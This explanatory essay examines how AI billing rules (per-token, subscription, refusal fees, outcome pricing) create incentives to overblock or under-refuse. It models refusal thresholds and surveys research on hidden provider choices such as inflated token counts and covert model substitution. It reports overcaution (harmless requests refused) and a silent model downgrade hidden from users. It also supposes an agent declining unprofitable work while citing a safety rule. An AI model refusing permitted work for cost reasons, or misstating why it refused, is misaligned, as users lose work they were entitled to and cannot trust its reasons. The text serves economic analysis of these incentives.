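# How Billing and Pricing Shape AI Refusals and Overblocking

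## How AI services refuse requests and how they charge

An AI service sells the use of a trained model. A customer sends a request, usually in text, and gets back an answer, computer code, a picture or a video. The large services refuse some requests, and a refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. Services charge by the amount of text the model processes, by the finished picture, by the result for the customer's business, or by the month. When a service refuses a paying customer's request, its billing rule determines who bears the cost. That rule may give a company a reason to refuse more or less often than its own safety rules require.

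### The path of a request

Suppose a student types a chemistry question into a homework app that sends it to another company's model. Often a safety classifier, a separate program that can block requests or outputs, checks the question first. Google Cloud, which rents out Google's Gemini models, says its filters can stop a prompt before it reaches the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filter that customers configure themselves. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer chooses policies (topics to ban, words to catch, personal data to mask), and the filter checks the incoming text against all of them in parallel. If it finds a breach, the app receives a preset message and AWS discards the model's run. When the check blocks a request before the model starts, the service has used little computing beyond what the classifier needed.

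Blocking a request saves less when the classifier works from inside the model, because the model must start processing the request before the classifier can flag it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a system in which a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's first generation of classifiers. The increase is small because the probe reuses work that the model does anyway.

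In both arrangements the customer sees a pre-output refusal, a block that arrives before any part of the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives a sample record with 412 tokens read, none written, and a label for the policy area, cybersecurity. (A token is the unit of text in which companies count and price model use, about four characters of English.) When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it holds back the reply while it runs extra checks, and the user receives no tokens if a check fails. OpenAI does not specify how much of the answer the model has written by then, so a refusal that shows the user no output may still have used a good deal of computing.

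If a question passes the classifier, the model can still decline it in ordinary text (a model-written refusal). The service then pays for the model to read the whole question and write a reply, though two or three sentences of apology are far shorter than a worked solution. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes these refusals as standard text responses, and the app receives them like any other reply.

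Many services stream their replies, sending the words as the model writes them, and a classifier can check the text as it goes out. A mid-stream refusal stops a reply after part of it has reached the customer. The student might get only the opening lines of an explanation. The service has already used computing power to process the question and generate those lines, but Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial reply. Developers must also remove or reword the turn that triggered the classifier, or the refusals will continue.

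An output block comes last and wastes the most work, because a filter withholds what the model has already finished. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the picture generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes text classifiers that refuse some requests before drawing begins, and a monitoring model that inspects both the input and the finished picture. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. In the generator's standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The prompt check flagged 529 of the 685, and the image check caught another 129. In live use, the generator would have drawn each of those 129 pictures in full before the block.

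Companies also report refusals to the app in different ways, which affects how easily they can avoid charging for them. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a classifier refusal is a successful response labeled "refusal". According to Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini API, a blocked input or response produces an error. A billing system can easily leave either kind off the invoice. A model-written refusal has neither signal, so a company that wanted to waive the charge would first have to read the responses to tell refusals from answers.

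A refusal can lead to another attempt. Anthropic lets developers name a fallback model, which takes over when a classifier refuses a request to the first model. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people whose permitted request has failed to try a narrower one. Each new attempt uses more computing and, under some billing rules, costs the customer more.

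### Overblocking and under-refusal

Safety checks can block too much or too little. Anthropic gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the international ban on chemical weapons. If a student asks for help balancing an equation and a classifier blocks the question because it mentions chlorine gas, the classifier has produced a false positive. Refusing a harmless request like this is called overblocking. The opposite error is under-refusal, in which a service fulfills a request that its own rules prohibit. For example, a picture service that forbids realistic fakes of real people under-refuses if it generates a convincing photograph of a local politician taking a bribe.

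Well-funded systems still refuse harmless requests and miss forbidden content. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in two thousand, not counting any that the model itself declined. The first generation of classifiers had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In OpenAI's picture test, 27 of the 685 forbidden images, or 3.9%, got past both layers of checks. The generator's thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, produced forbidden images less often (464 out of 6,944), but the checks missed 12.5% of them. OpenAI designed the prompts to provoke violations, so the test's rates do not apply to ordinary use.

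A company that makes its classifier stricter blocks more dangerous requests, such as weapons questions, but also more harmless ones, such as homework. Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic's system passes a suspicious exchange to a second, more powerful classifier instead of refusing it at once, which uses extra computing on a small share of traffic and spares some harmless requests. OpenAI reported in a September 2026 safety overview that its model GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Overblocking therefore depends partly on how much a company spends on computing and training, and how much it gains from that spending depends on what a mistaken refusal costs it.

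### Ways of charging

Under per-token pricing, customers pay for each token the model reads (input) and each token it writes (output). OpenAI's formula for business customers multiplies the number of each, in millions, by its rate and adds the results. A third term covers cached input, which is text kept from an earlier request and billed at a discount. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists late-November 2026 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, and $8 and $40 for the larger GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows the same five-to-one ratio, with Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20.

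At these rates, the seller earns less from a short refusal than from a full answer, but the relative difference shrinks as the input gets longer. If the student's question runs to 1,000 tokens and the solution to 800, the exchange brings in one cent on GPT-6.2 Sol, while a billed refusal of 50 tokens brings in a quarter of a cent. If the student pastes in a textbook chapter and the input grows to 20,000 tokens, the full answer brings in 4.8 cents and the refusal 4.05 cents. Most of the bill is then for input, which the seller charges for whether or not the model helps.

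Under completion-only pricing, a provider charges only when it delivers a finished output. An image company that charges this way earns nothing from an image its own filter blocks, even though it has already generated the image. Under outcome pricing, a provider charges for a business result, such as a customer complaint that its AI agent resolves without passing it to human staff. A refusal usually produces no result, so the provider earns no fee.

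Two further arrangements change when the customer pays. With prepaid credits, the customer buys a balance and the service draws it down, often at ordinary per-token rates. With a subscription and a usage quota, the customer pays a flat fee for a limited amount of use in a given period. Refusals don't change the fee, but they may use up part of the subscriber's allowance.

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) counts how often companies use these methods. Pratik Gupta works at the payments company Stripe but did the study independently, recording public price pages on 16 and 17 September 2026. The core sample is the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI companies. It has 52 products because OpenAI and Anthropic each appear twice, once for their developer programming interface and once for their consumer app.

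| How the customer pays | Products |
|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | 16 |
| Metered use, billed afterwards | 7 |
| Prepaid credits | 2 |
| Fee per user, plus charges for extra use | 2 |
| Flat fee per user | 1 |
| Per outcome | 1 |
| No public price | 23 |

Subscriptions with a quota account for 16 of the 29 products with a visible pricing model, or 55%. This share depends on judgement, because many products combine a monthly fee that includes an allowance with metered charges for use beyond it. When Gupta reassigned the borderline cases, the share ranged from 45% to 61%. Also changing how the survey splits companies into products widened the range to between 41% and 65%. Quota subscriptions remained the largest group throughout. Gupta did all the main coding alone. A second person coded a fifth of the wider dataset blind and chose the same category as Gupta for 8 of the 11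 products that had a pricing category.

The 23 products without a public price are a larger problem. Twelve of them direct visitors to book a demonstration or contact a sales team, which suggests negotiated contracts, and Gupta cannot tell whether those contracts resemble the public offers. Even public prices appear on marketing pages, and large customers may pay on other terms. The sample also leans towards companies that were already prominent in 2026 and publish in English. A count of products is a poor guide to the volume of requests, since OpenAI's API counts as one product however many requests it handles.

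Gupta's categories only partly match the ones that matter for refusals. Per-token pricing falls into two of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell tokens against prepaid credits, while Cohere, another model developer, bills for them afterwards. Completion-only pricing has no category of its own, so an image service that sells monthly credits counts as a quota subscription whether or not a blocked picture uses up credits. The word "credit" can mean money paid in advance, a share of a monthly allowance, or a company's own unit of computing capacity.

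Outside the core sample, 12 of 14 cloud platforms charged by consumption. Outcome pricing appeared only in customer service, at Sierra (the only case in the table) and at three companies Gupta had picked for their unusual pricing. Gupta's explanation is that a resolved query can serve as a billing event because buyer and seller can both observe and audit it.

### Four parties to one refusal

The student's question involves up to four parties. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. A cloud host, such as AWS, may run it on its own machines and sell access. The application developer builds the homework app, and the student is the end user. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does when it hosts its own Gemini models. The billing unit can also depend on where a customer buys access. Anthropic bills customers who buy Claude through certain cloud marketplaces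 in "Claude Consumption Units", worth one cent each, instead of directly by the token.

Every party except the student can refuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points application developers to a free moderation check and suggests that they may prefer to build their own filter. A student told that the app cannot help may be unable to tell whose rule applied. Some reasons to refuse are unrelated to price. OpenAI warns that repeated violations can lead to a developer's whole organisation losing access to its models, which gives the developer a reason to block doubtful questions before they reach OpenAI.

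The four parties also have different financial interests. If the student pays the app a flat monthly fee and the app pays for the model by the token, a long answer costs the app's maker more than a short refusal does, while the model developer earns more from the long answer. A host that charges for its filter, as AWS does, collects that fee even when the filter blocks the question. The student loses time and perhaps part of a monthly allowance. These contracts differ in who pays when a service refuses a request.

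## When refusing pays: a worked model

A provider that cared only about profit would refuse a request whenever refusing was more profitable than answering. That depends on its prices, the damage a harmful answer would do to the provider, and the business it would lose by turning away a harmless user. The short calculation below combines these factors. Most of its dollar amounts are invented, so it can show whether each billing rule encourages or discourages refusals, but not how often a real company refuses.

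### The refusal threshold

A provider that receives a question about chlorine gas usually cannot tell who sent it or why, so it can only estimate the probability, p, that the request is harmful. If it answers, it earns a margin Ma, the price of the answer minus the cost of computing it. If the request is harmful, it also loses L in damages, fines and reputation. On average, answering earns Ma − pL.

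If the provider refuses, it earns a margin Mr, which is negative when it pays for computing and charges nothing. If the request was harmless, it loses an amount G in goodwill, because annoyed customers buy less or leave. On average, refusing earns Mr − (1 − p)G. Setting the two averages equal and solving for p gives the refusal threshold:

p* = (Ma − Mr + G) / (L + G)

The provider refuses any request riskier than p*, so a lower threshold means more refusals. Charging for refusals raises Mr, which lowers the threshold. A larger L also lowers it, while a larger G normally raises it.

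Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. A provider can use the same exercise to compare profits. Suppose an answer earns two cents and a refusal earns 0.2 cents, while each harmful request answered loses $10 (L) and each harmless request refused loses five cents in goodwill (G). If ten of the 1,000 senders are harmful, answering them all earns $20 and loses $100, for a net loss of $80. Refusing them all earns $2 and loses $49.50, for a net loss of $47.50, so the provider refuses. If only two are harmful, answering breaks even and refusing has a net loss of $47.90, so the provider answers. Refusing becomes the better choice when more than 0.68% of senders are harmful, or about seven in 1,000. A provider can therefore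 gain by refusing a message even when more than 99% of its senders are harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold for any yes-or-no decision in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. One example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those values, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, and a $100 payment if it is above 15.5%.

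Elkan points out that multiplying every amount by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged, so only the ratios between the invented numbers matter here. Elkan also warns against measuring forgone profits from inconsistent starting points. The gap between Ma and Mr already includes the sale a provider loses by refusing, so G should include only later losses.

### Four billing rules

Suppose an answer costs the provider one cent to compute and a refusal costs a tenth of a cent. Under per-token pricing, the customer pays three cents for the answer and 0.3 cents for a refusal, if the service bills refusals at all. Those prices are realistic for a short exchange. The programmer Simon Willison lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 250-token question costs three cents with a 700-token answer and 0.3 cents with a 25-token refusal.

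The table keeps L at $10 and compares four billing rules, first with G at five cents and then with G at $1.

| Billing rule | Ma | Mr | Threshold if G = $0.05 | Threshold if G = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, refusals billed | $0.020 | $0.002 | 0.68% | 9.25% |
| Per token, refusals free | $0.020 | −$0.001 | 0.71% | 9.28% |
| Flat subscription | −$0.010 | −$0.001 | 0.41% | 9.01% |
| Per token, $0.05 fee per refusal | $0.020 | $0.049 | 0.21% | 8.83% |

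With G at five cents, billing refusals by the token earns the provider 0.3 cents per refusal and only lowers the threshold from 0.71% to 0.68%. A flat subscription has a larger effect because the subscriber pays the same fee whether or not the service answers. Each answer then costs the provider a cent and brings in no extra revenue, so refusing saves 0.9 cents. A fee per refusal, which xAI charges for some blocked requests, has the largest effect. It makes a refusal more than twice as profitable as an answer, and only the goodwill cost keeps the provider from refusing everything.

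The first two rows are close only because the question is short. If the customer attaches a document and the input grows to 20,000 tokens, the input alone costs 16 cents at the Fable price. This example assumes that computing still takes a third of the price and that the model reads the whole document before it refuses. A service that bills refusals collects the 16 cents either way, and the threshold stays at 0.68%. If refusals are free, the service loses the 16 cents when it refuses, and the threshold rises to 2.3%. A provider that waives the charge therefore has much more reason to answer a doubtful request about a long document than an equally risky one about a single sentence.

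### When goodwill outweighs billing

When G is $1, all four thresholds fall between 8.8% and 9.3%. Billing affects the thresholds only through Ma − Mr, which ranges from −2.9 cents under the refusal fee to 2.1 cents when refusals are free. With G at five cents, G + Ma − Mr ranges from 2.1 to 7.1 cents, so the highest threshold is more than three times the lowest. With G at $1, the sum ranges from 97.1 cents to $1.02, so the highest threshold is only 5% above the lowest.

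The gap between the highest and lowest thresholds hardly shrinks in percentage points, from 0.50 with the small G to 0.45 with the large one. How many customers a change of billing rule affects therefore depends on how many requests fall inside that gap. If most traffic is nearly harmless, far more requests will have a risk between 0.2% and 0.7% than between 8.8% and 9.3%. The billing rule then changes the treatment of many requests when goodwill is worth little, but few when it is worth a lot.

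G is probably large for professional customers who need an answer quickly. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams while they respond to an attack, and urges organisations to move toward "operational sovereignty" over their defensive AI. A provider that loses such a team as a customer loses far more than the margin on one answer. The post comes from a security vendor and doesn't estimate the loss in dollars.

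Billing can also change G. A customer charged five cents when a harmless question is refused is likely to be angrier than one charged nothing. If the fee raises G from five cents to ten, the threshold under the refusal fee rises from 0.21% to 0.70%, almost the same as when refusals are free. A fee per refusal increases overblocking only if it brings in more than it adds to G.

All of this assumes that customers notice a false positive, and they may not. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 at first silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Users learned of this from a 319-page safety document. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and promised to show users every such switch. A silent downgrade is milder than a refusal because the customer still gets an answer, but it shows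 that a provider can restrict service without the affected customers knowing. It also shows that the provider can lose goodwill late and all at once, when someone discloses the practice.

If customers never noticed, G would be zero, and the thresholds under the two ordinary per-token rules would fall to 0.18% and 0.21%. The thresholds for the subscription and the refusal fee would be negative, so the provider would profit from refusing every request. Answering even the safest request is worthwhile only if G exceeds 0.9 cents under the subscription and 2.9 cents under the fee, so in this model the provider answers subscribers to avoid losing them.

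### Retries

Suppose half of refused customers try again, perhaps rewording the request or sending it to another of the provider's models, and the second attempt succeeds, earns the usual margin and does no harm. On average, this adds half the margin on an answer (Ma) to the margin on a refusal (Mr). A seller of tokens therefore recovers part of the lost sale. With G at five cents, its threshold falls from 0.68% to 0.58% when it bills refusals, from 0.71% to 0.61% when they are free, and from 0.21% to 0.11% under the refusal fee. Under the subscription, the threshold rises from 0.41% to 0.46%, because each retry costs the provider a cent, or half a cent per refusal on average, and brings in no revenue.

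The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second attempt is harmless. If resent requests are as risky as the originals, refusing prevents only half the expected harm, and the threshold for billed refusals rises to 1.15%. Retries lower that threshold only if the second attempt carries less than about 30% of the risk of the first. A customer who eventually gets an answer may also be less annoyed, which would reduce G and lower the threshold.

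Anthropic's fallback system retries refused requests automatically, and the developer pays for the retry at the fallback model's rates. For some policy areas the fallback model is less capable than the first, which fits the case where a retry is safer than the first attempt. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the system sends later requests that allow fallback straight to the model that answered. This limits the revenue from repeated refusals, because the developer does not keep paying for attempts that would predictably fail. The figure of one half is invented, and a service with automatic fallback could come much closer to one.

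### The threshold that is best for society

A calculation for society as a whole leaves out the prices. Three cents paid by the student is three cents received by the provider, and the two cancel. The same holds for a fee on refusals. What remains is the value of the answer to a harmless user (V), the full harm that a harmful request does to anyone (H), and the extra computing that an answer needs, which is 0.9 cents in the example. Goodwill mostly drops out as well. When an annoyed customer moves to a competitor, the competitor gains what the provider loses, and V already counts the answer that the customer missed. The best threshold for society is then:

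(V − $0.009) / (V + H)

This formula has the same form as the provider's, but it uses the user's value instead of the provider's goodwill and the full harm instead of the provider's share. Suppose an answer is worth 50 cents to a harmless user. The provider still loses $10 when it answers a harmful request, regardless of the harm to others, and G is again five cents.

| Full harm H | Best threshold | Which billing rules refuse too much or too little |
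|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4.7% | All four refuse too much |
| $100 | 0.49% | Subscription and refusal fee refuse too much; both ordinary per-token rules refuse too little |
| $1,000 | 0.05% | All four refuse too little |

In the first row, the provider bears the whole harm and still refuses far too often. It risks $10 to earn two cents and protect five cents of goodwill, while the student would gain 50 cents. In the last row, the provider bears a hundredth of the harm, so it answers requests it would refuse if it bore all of it. In between, for harms from about $69 to $234, which error the provider makes depends on the billing rule.

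At $100 of harm, two distortions partly offset each other: the provider bears too little of the harm, and it loses too little when it turns away a harmless user. A provider that bills refusals by the token and bears a tenth of the harm has a threshold of 0.68%, fairly close to the best value of 0.49%. If a court made it pay the full $100, its threshold would drop to 0.07%, and it would refuse many requests that are worth answering. Making providers pay for more of the harm therefore improves their decisions only up to a point, unless they also lose more when they refuse harmless users. If G equalled V and L equalled H, all four rules would come close to the best threshold, and the flat subscription would match it exactly because it doesn't charge for individual requests.

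Providers have several reasons to expect to pay for only part of the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that cannot pay for all the damage they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. Such a party does too much of the risky activity and takes too little care while doing it. For an AI provider, that means answering requests it should refuse and spending too little on detecting them.

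The largest AI companies have more to lose than the party in Shavell's example, but the harms they could cause are also larger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. No company could pay for harm on that scale, so L cannot rise much above the value of the company.

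Insurance would not necessarily close the gap. A premium that reflected the full expected loss would make the provider bear all of it, but Shavell shows that a risk-neutral party, like the profit-seeker in this model, buys no cover for losses that exceed its assets, because it would be paying to insure damage it would otherwise never have to compensate.

The legal rule also affects L. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that the negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care removes the liability entirely. But it can leave a party doing too much of the activity, even when the party could afford to pay for the harm. If courts applied a negligence rule to AI providers, a provider with adequate filters would owe nothing for the harm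 they missed, and L would include only the damage to its reputation.

The harm may also fall on a different company in the chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes in its main model that only the businesses deploying an AI model bear the cost of accidents, and finds that the developer may then invest too little in safety.

### Assumptions that could fail

The model assumes that someone at the provider compares margins when deciding what to refuse. Published refusal policies describe a different process. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests on five properties, none of which is the price of the answer. They include how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

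Anthropic's constitution comes closer to the model, since it says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. In the formula, with refusals billed by the token and G at five cents, those thresholds correspond to losses of about $68 and $68,000 per harmful answer. But the constitution counts harm to the world as well as legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, and it tells Claude not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people. An AI that followed those instructions would be nearer to the social threshold than to the profit-seeking one.

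Anthropic is also not legally bound to maximise profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. That duty permits a threshold that costs the company money, but doesn't require any particular threshold.

Companies also lack full control over where the threshold lies. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the threshold separately from a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and finds that adding a blank image moves it. A blank image changes neither the harm nor the price, so part of the threshold must be a by-product of training. Models also differ in more than strictness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds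 almost no correlation between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. If the models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones.

Even a provider that weighed its margins might use one threshold for all its price plans. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and policy area according to the model's capability, and does not mention price plans. If half the requests came from per-token customers whose refusals are billed and half from flat-rate subscribers, with the same mix of risks, the most profitable shared threshold would be 0.54%. Per-token customers would then get more refusals than would be most profitable under their own contract, and subscribers would get fewer. Refusal rates would be the same on both plans, even though both contracts had influenced the threshold.

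The provider also needs a good estimate of p. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases in roughly the right order but give probabilities that are too extreme, and advises setting the cut-off by testing on real data. For an AI service, the error in the classifier's estimate could easily exceed the difference between 0.68% and 0.71%. The gap between 0.71% and the refusal fee's 0.21% would be easier to act on.

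In the model, the billing rule is fixed and the refusals follow from it, but a company can also base its billing on how accurate its refusals are. Anthropic, for example, bills pre-output refusals only in policy areas where it has measured few false positives.

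## Published models of AI pricing and hidden provider choices

When Anthropic charges for a refusal, the customer relies on Anthropic's own measurement of how rarely its classifier makes mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard, where a seller can act against the buyer in ways the buyer cannot see. AI services give sellers many opportunities to do this because the customer sees the reply and the bill but not the work behind them. Researchers have modelled how prices can give a provider an incentive to inflate token counts, run too much or too little computation, or substitute a cheaper model. Their models leave out safety refusals, so applying the results to refusals is an inference.

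The pricing models also treat an AI and the company that runs it as a single profit-seeker. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that this partly conflates AI agents with their providers. The difference matters because pricing can influence a refusal the model writes only if the company lets pricing influence the model's training or instructions.

### Token counts

The simplest hidden choice is how many tokens to bill. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. Suppose a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much, and the user would see the same word. The provider's profit is the price of the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the real ones and producing the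 false report. Splitting tokens at random costs almost nothing, so nearly all the extra revenue is profit.

Competition can make token overreporting worse. If a new provider halves its advertised price per token and reports twice as many tokens, it earns as much per answer as an honest rival and attracts customers with the lower price.

One defence is to make providers publish the probability of each token, so that users can challenge implausible spellings. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible spelling is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their shortcut splits several tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it is not. On 600 chatbot prompts, it let a provider of a small Llama model overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model could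 choose from a wide range of tokens. With two tighter limits on that range, the maximum fell to 1.8% and 0.28%.

They propose charging by the character. They show that if prices add up token by token, a provider can never profit from misreporting tokens only if each token's price is the sum of its characters' prices. This is because any two ways of splitting the same text into tokens must cost the same, and one way is to make every character its own token. "Damascus" is then billed as eight characters however the provider splits it. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token would charge $2.50 per million characters. Its average margin would stay the same, although it would earn more on some answers and less on others.

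The proof compares different reports of the same text, but a provider that refuses sends a different text. A 50-token refusal has about 200 characters and an 800-token solution about 3,200, so the solution earns 16 times as much output revenue whether the provider charges by the token or by the character. This suggests that charging by the character would stop a provider from inflating the bill for a refusal but would not change its incentive to prefer long answers.

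*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways a provider could covertly lengthen replies. All five raise the bill substantially, while the replies stay about as useful. A provider could do the same to a refusal by turning one sentence into three paragraphs of explanation. In the paper's audit, the user adds a similar lengthening instruction and measures the effect. If the reply hardly grows, the provider has probably lengthened it already. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence over many replies to detect false token counts. A customer could audit refusals in a similar way by regularly sending requests known to be harmless. That would reveal overblocking, but not whether the provider had a financial motive for it.

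### Hidden computation

Many services produce text that the customer never sees, such as a model's reasoning or several draft answers from which the service picks one. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare two ways of charging for it:

metered bill = b + p_h × H

fixed bill = P

Here b is a base charge, H is the number of hidden tokens and p_h is the price of each. P does not depend on how much computation the service uses. A model developer collects the payment and pays a cloud host to run the model. One of the two decides how many candidate answers to generate.

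Suppose the developer and the host split the revenue, and the host pays for the computing and controls the number of candidates. Under the metered bill, extra candidates bring both companies more revenue, and the host picks the larger number if its share of that revenue exceeds the extra computing cost. Under the fixed bill, extra candidates add cost but no revenue, so the host picks the smaller number. The contract between the two companies can override the effect of the customer's price, however. A host that receives a set fee for its capacity prefers the smaller number under both bills.

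Feng and Stiller ran 106 programming tasks on five deployments of openly available models, three times each, with one candidate answer and with eight. The service delivered the first candidate that passed a fixed set of tests, and abstained if none passed. They calculated what each billing rule would have earned, setting the fixed price at the average of the metered bills. The table gives dollars per 1,000 requests for one run of Qwen3.8 with thinking mode off, assuming an equal split of revenue.

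| Amount | Metered bill, one candidate | Metered bill, eight candidates | Fixed bill, one candidate | Fixed bill, eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's bill | 14.27 | 98.55 | 57.77 | 57.77 |
| Computing cost | 18.67 | 37.15 | 18.67 | 37.15 |
| Developer's profit | 7.13 | 49.27 | 28.89 | 28.89 |
| Host's profit | −11.54 | 12.13 | 10.22 | −8.26 |

The host won't accept a loss, so the only number of candidates the two companies can agree on is eight under the metered bill and one under the fixed bill. This result held in all three runs. It also held with thinking switched on, except in one run where the fixed price left the developer indifferent. A third deployment, Qwen3.5, could not cover its costs under either rule, and the other two had no matching market price. The answers and computing times are measurements, but no real customer or supplier responded to these prices.

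More computation is worthwhile for society only if correct answers are valuable enough. Let v be the value of a correct answer to the user, d the loss from a wrong one and ℓ the cost of each second of waiting. Δq⁺ and Δq⁻ are the increases in the chances of a correct and a wrong answer when the service generates more candidates, Δτ is the extra waiting time and ΔC the extra computing cost. If metering leads to the larger number of candidates and customers buy under both rules, the two rules are equally good when v equals:

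v* = (d × Δq⁻ + ℓ × Δτ + ΔC) / Δq⁺

The metered bill is better for society when a correct answer is worth more than v* to the user, and the fixed bill is better when it is worth less. In the run shown in the table, eight candidates gave 19 more correct answers and eight more wrong ones. For a user who loses $1 from a wrong answer, doesn't mind waiting and has no alternative service, v* is about 52 cents. The fixed bill is therefore better if a correct answer is worth between 38 and 52 cents to that user. Below 38 cents, the user would not pay for the metered service.

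The closest thing to a refusal in this model is an abstention, which happens when the service finds no answer good enough to deliver and is unrelated to safety. Customers pay for abstentions under both rules. In the same run, the service abstained on 48 of the 106 tasks with one candidate and on 21 with eight. Under the fixed price, customers would have paid 5.8 cents for each of the 48 tasks and received nothing. A provider that earns the same whether or not it delivers has a reason to stop trying early. By analogy, it might refuse a suspicious request immediately instead of paying for a second, more careful check.

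Feng and Stiller do not test a price that waives the charge for abstentions, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose one company owns both the model and the machines and charges about 8.6 cents per delivered answer, which brings in the same average revenue as the fixed price. It would earn a profit of about $28 per 1,000 requests with one candidate and $32 with eight, so it would choose eight. Under the ordinary fixed price, it would earn $39 with one and $21 with eight, so it would choose one. Waiving the charge therefore makes the extra candidates worthwhile, but it also pays the company for every wrong answer it delivers, and wrong answers rise from eight to 16. Waiving the fee for safety refusals would carry the same risk, because the provider would gain by delivering answers it should have withheld.

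The result also depends on who pays for the computing. If a separate cloud host received half the revenue, it would lose about $3 per 1,000 requests with eight candidates per request, so it would insist on only one. A waiver might then not reduce abstentions.

Concern for future business can also counteract the effect of a fixed price. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) includes a benefit to the provider from accurate answers, beyond the fee, that represents reputation and customer retention. This benefit resembles the goodwill term in the refusal threshold. In the model, the user can leave and the provider can decline to offer the service at all, but the provider can't refuse a single request because of its content.

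### Paying for quality

A provider can also save money by switching models. If a hospital pays by the token for an advanced model to summarize medical notes, the provider can send some of the notes to a cheaper model, and the hospital may attribute a poor summary to chance. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes that the customer score each output automatically and pay according to the score.

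Suppose the advanced model passes a test 80% of the time, the cheap one passes 50% of the time, and the advanced model costs one cent more per task. If the customer pays only for a pass, using the advanced model raises the chance of payment by 30 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 3.33 cents to cover the extra cent. If the cheap model passed 70% of the time, the payment would have to be at least ten cents.

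The main theorem extends this to many models and scores. The customer needs to know how often each model gets each score, but only an upper limit, b, on the difference in cost. The best contract then works like a statistical test of whether the advanced model wrote the output, multiplied by a sum of money. Such a test can mistake a cheap model's output for the advanced model's, or the reverse. R is the lowest achievable sum of these two error rates for the cheap model that is hardest to distinguish from the advanced one. The smallest maximum payment that works is b / (1 − R). In the example, R is 50% plus 20%, which again gives 3.33 cents.

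Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts for three sizes of the Code Llama model on two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed higher payments because the largest model was less clearly ahead of the others. Not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the payments by about 15% on both sets. For conversation, they used GPT-4's scores, from one to ten, for three sizes of Llama 2. When they minimised the maximum payment, the best contract that never paid less for a higher score offered nothing for the lowest scores, a standard fee for the middle ones and a bonus for the highest.

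A payment for quality can also be too small to produce any work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) consider an agent that is paid a share of the value of its output and chooses both a model and a token budget. The agent spends nothing if the first token costs more than the agent's share of the value that token adds. The share must be larger still for reasoning models that use many tokens before they produce anything useful. A customer could mistake an agent that does no work for one that refuses. A provider paid this way might decline difficult requests because they are unprofitable but cite a safety rule as the reason.

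### When a grader fails every refusal

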